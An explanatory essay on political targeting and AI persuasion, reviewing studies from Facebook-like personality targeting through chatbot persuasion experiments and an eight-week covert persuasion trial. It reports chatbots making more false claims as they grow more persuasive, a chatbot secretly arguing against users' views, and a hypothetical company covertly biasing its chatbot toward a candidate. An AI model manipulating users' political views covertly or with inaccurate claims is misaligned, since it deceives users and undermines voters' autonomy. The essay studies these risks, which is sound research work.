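Suppose half of all voters are outgoing and half are reserved, and a campaign has made one advertisement for each type. Each advertisement wins over 3 percent of the people it suits and 2 percent of the others. The campaign can reach 250,000 people. If it shows all of them the same advertisement, it wins over 2.5 percent, or 6,250.

In practice the campaign guesses people's personalities correctly only 60 percent of the time. Its theory about which advertisement suits which type has a 70 percent chance of being right, and if the theory is wrong, the campaign matches each advertisement to the wrong type.

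| | Share who see the advertisement that suits them | People won over | Gain from targeting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same advertisement for everyone | 50% | 6,250 | 0 |
| Perfect targeting | 100% | 7,500 | 1,250 |
| Personality guessed with 60% accuracy | 60% | 6,500 | 250 |
| The same, with a 70% chance that the theory is right | 54% | 6,350 | 100 |

If $a$ is the accuracy of the guesses, $b$ the chance that the theory is right and $d$ the difference between a suitable and an unsuitable advertisement, the average gain over showing everyone the same one is

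$$(2a-1)(2b-1)\,\frac{d}{2}$$

The campaign could truthfully say that it predicted personality better than chance, probably chose the right advertisements and won over 6,350 people, but targeting accounts for only 100 of them. Showing everyone a single advertisement that persuaded 2.6 percent of them would have won over more people.

### From Facebook likes to matched advertisements

The 60 percent in the example is realistic. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of about 58,000 American Facebook users who had shared their "likes" and taken personality tests. The researchers condensed each person's likes into 100 numbers, then used these to predict traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. Personality was harder to predict, with predicted scores correlating with test scores at about 0.4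 for openness and extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. If the scores follow a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.4 place 63 percent of people on the correct side of the average, and those with a correlation of 0.3 place 60 percent there.

The political prediction was more accurate but less useful to an American campaign, which can often get people's party registration from public voter files.

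In 2017, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether matching advertisements to people's personalities made them more persuasive, using Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target by personality, so the team targeted people who had liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts. Advertisements that matched the audience's supposed personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than the others.

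These percentages are large partly because few people responded. In one experiment, the beauty advertisements reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. If matched and mismatched advertisements had each reached half of these women, a 50 percent advantage would have meant about 234 purchases against 156. A mismatched advertisement is also a weak benchmark, because an advertiser who gave up targeting would use the best general advertisement available.

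In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection, that Facebook did not assign the advertisements at random. Its software learns who responds to each advertisement and shows it to more people like them, so the people who saw matched advertisements may have differed from those who saw mismatched ones. Matz's team replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Such differences may not explain all of the results, but without random assignment nobody can tell how much of the 40 or 50 percent came from matching.

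### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, an offshoot of the British company SCL, sold this idea to American campaigns. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, supplied the company with data from a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends, and Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. In 2016 Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, said the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In its marketing, the company claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans.

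The company worked for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination, and then for Donald Trump, who won the presidency. Like Simulmatics after Kennedy's victory, it gained a reputation from a close win that nobody could trace to its advice. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, said he hadn't used the company's personality targeting because he didn't think it worked, though he had reason to want the credit himself.

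The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, investigated the company and reported her final findings to Parliament in October 2020. She found that it had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. The claim about 5,000 pieces of data appeared exaggerated, and some of the company's staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She also found no significant involvement by the company in the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, beyond some early work on data from the UK Independence Party.

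Personal data was misused, and the Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 for its part. She investigated whether the companies had broken the law, but she did not measure whether the advertisements had changed any votes. The best available evidence on that question comes from experiments on other campaigns.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters and left others alone. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Contact months before the election sometimes changed opinions, but these changes usually faded by election day. Campaigns were more persuasive when they put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters, and in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

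Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential race, on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The effects were similarly small whatever the message, the sender or the audience.

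That similarity weakens the case for targeting. As *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) explains, fitting messages to people helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message. If everybody responds best to the same advertisement, the campaign should show it to everybody.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how much targeting could make messages more persuasive. They tested many messages on a sample of Americans, used a program to predict which message would suit which people, and then tried its choices on new participants. Targeted messages were about 70 percent more effective on average than the alternatives, but the advantage was clear for an immigration bill and not for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Using more than one trait to choose the message brought no further gain. A 70 percent increase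 would also leave a small effect small, raising 0.7 points to 1.2, for example.

### Conversations with AI

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest test of chatbot persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

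Conversations with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained. The study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
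| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information made the models only about 5 percent more persuasive, even though it included people's own explanations of their views, which should guide a political argument better than a personality score guessed from likes. Part of the reason may be that a chatbot that starts with no information about someone can still learn their objections from their first reply.

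Smaller studies have produced conflicting results on personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model was more persuasive than humans in online debates when it was given its opponent's age, politics and other details, but not clearly so without them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one. The *Science* study had a large enough sample to detect an effect of half a point, so its estimate deserves the most weight.

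The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a model with every advantage would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or almost seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation in the study had about one inaccurate claim.

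The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a model needing a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### Chatbots that support a candidate

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections and published the results in *Nature* in the same week. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada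 and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points.

These are points of preference, not percentages of the vote. On a scale from 0 (complete support for Trump) to 100 (complete support for Harris), a man who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Roughly one participant in 25 in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

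Bailey and Torres write that the American effect was about four times that of an average political advertisement. This fits the figure from Coppock's team, since 0.05 on a five-point scale is about one point on a 100-point scale. But the chatbot had people's attention for six minutes, while a typical television advertisement lasts thirty seconds, so the advertisement had a larger effect per minute.

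About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the experiments don't show what effect a hidden attempt would have.

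*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

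### Debate champions and canvassers

*The levers of political persuasion* suggested that AI could surpass even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. Several of the same researchers tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They had people discuss British political issues by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which.

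The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, 19 professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, four of them world champions, voted on which issues to use and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

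| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---:|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

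The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters, so it was not clearly better at choosing arguments. The experiment also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner could do. The result may not hold for speech, because people can talk much faster than they type.

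In a final experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Most of the effects wore off. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people made a new decision about donating four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

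### Getting people to act

A short-lived effect can still matter if the person acts at once. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

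The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the model changed opinions and how many people it got to sign. Models told to give information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but they increased signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight versions. A version that could combine all the techniques increased it by 23.7 points. The researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, because they had only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, and all eight produced fairly similar numbers of signatures.

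The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, although opinions changed mainly among those who had not. A campaign may therefore get more from a chatbot that reminds supporters to vote or donate than from one that argues with opponents. Supporters are probably also more willing to talk to it.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In almost all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studies people who use a chatbot for their own purposes while it looks for chances to persuade them.

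The team built its own chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from three states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end, people in one of these groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

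| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Range compatible with the data (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion may have had no effect on support for the monthly payment. Its effect on the broader measure of opinion was only just distinguishable from zero.

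One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the issue because it fits many everyday subjects, and they expected almost everyone in the first group to encounter it. After five weeks only a third had, so they added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40 percent had still never seen the chatbot mention it, even though the team was paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. Only 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration, and 0.04 percent about abortion.

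Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx0.07$$

standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The sentences about a basic income typically came to 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation and 212 in an open one.

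Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people gave their opinions straight after it, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the conversation's effect faded as in the British experiments, to about 40 percent of its initial size after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Some people may also have shifted their answers out of politeness, since they could see which view the open chatbot was arguing for. The British experiments suggest that politeness does not explain all of the effect, because part of it was still detectable there months later.

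People partly noticed even the hidden attempts. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they hadn't used it less during the study. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion directly, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately kept those restrained. A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade or by steering it towards biased sources.

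### From experiments to elections

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence. This raised fears for elections, as Krywko (2025) notes in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*. The prediction about ability has come true for typed conversations. The effect on elections also depends on how many people have such conversations, and *The levers of political persuasion* warned that getting people's attention outside a paid study might be the main obstacle.

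Suppose a campaign gets 2 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot, the conversation wins over a net 10 percent of them, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day. The campaign gains

$$0.02\times10\times0.4=0.08$$

percentage points of the vote. An advertisement that reaches 60 percent of voters and wins over only half a percent of them gains 0.12 points if its effect fades at the same rate. The chatbot is twenty times as persuasive but wins fewer votes. Either gain could decide an extremely close election, and the chatbot's would be two and a half times as large if people talked to it just before voting.

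Few people seek these conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. Velez and colleagues report that in late September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent of conversations the user asked whom to vote for.

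The experiments may understate people's interest in one respect. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they stayed for seven on average. Starting the conversation may be harder than keeping it going. Campaigns can contact voters first, and some tried AI text messages in the 2026 midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But voters have to reply, and they may resent being approached this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research forces people to see the message and doesn't ask whether they consider it legitimate.

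Rival messages reduce the effect further. In most of the experiments, people heard one side and answered a survey minutes later, while in an election the other side replies. If both candidates have equally persuasive chatbots that reach the same number of people, their effects on the result roughly cancel out. Such chatbots matter most when only one side has them. A company could create that imbalance by secretly instructing its own popular chatbot to favour one candidate, at least until someone noticed, so the weak result of the eight-week experiment is reassuring.

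Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuasion tool, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. This is good evidence against very large effects, but not against small ones. Final polls missed the 2026 midterms by 3.5 points on average, so nobody could have detected a half-point shift due to AI by comparing polls with results. Campaigns could measure small effects by randomly choosing which voters receive AI messages. American states record who voted, so researchers could measure the effect on turnout directly, but they would have to ask people whom they voted for.
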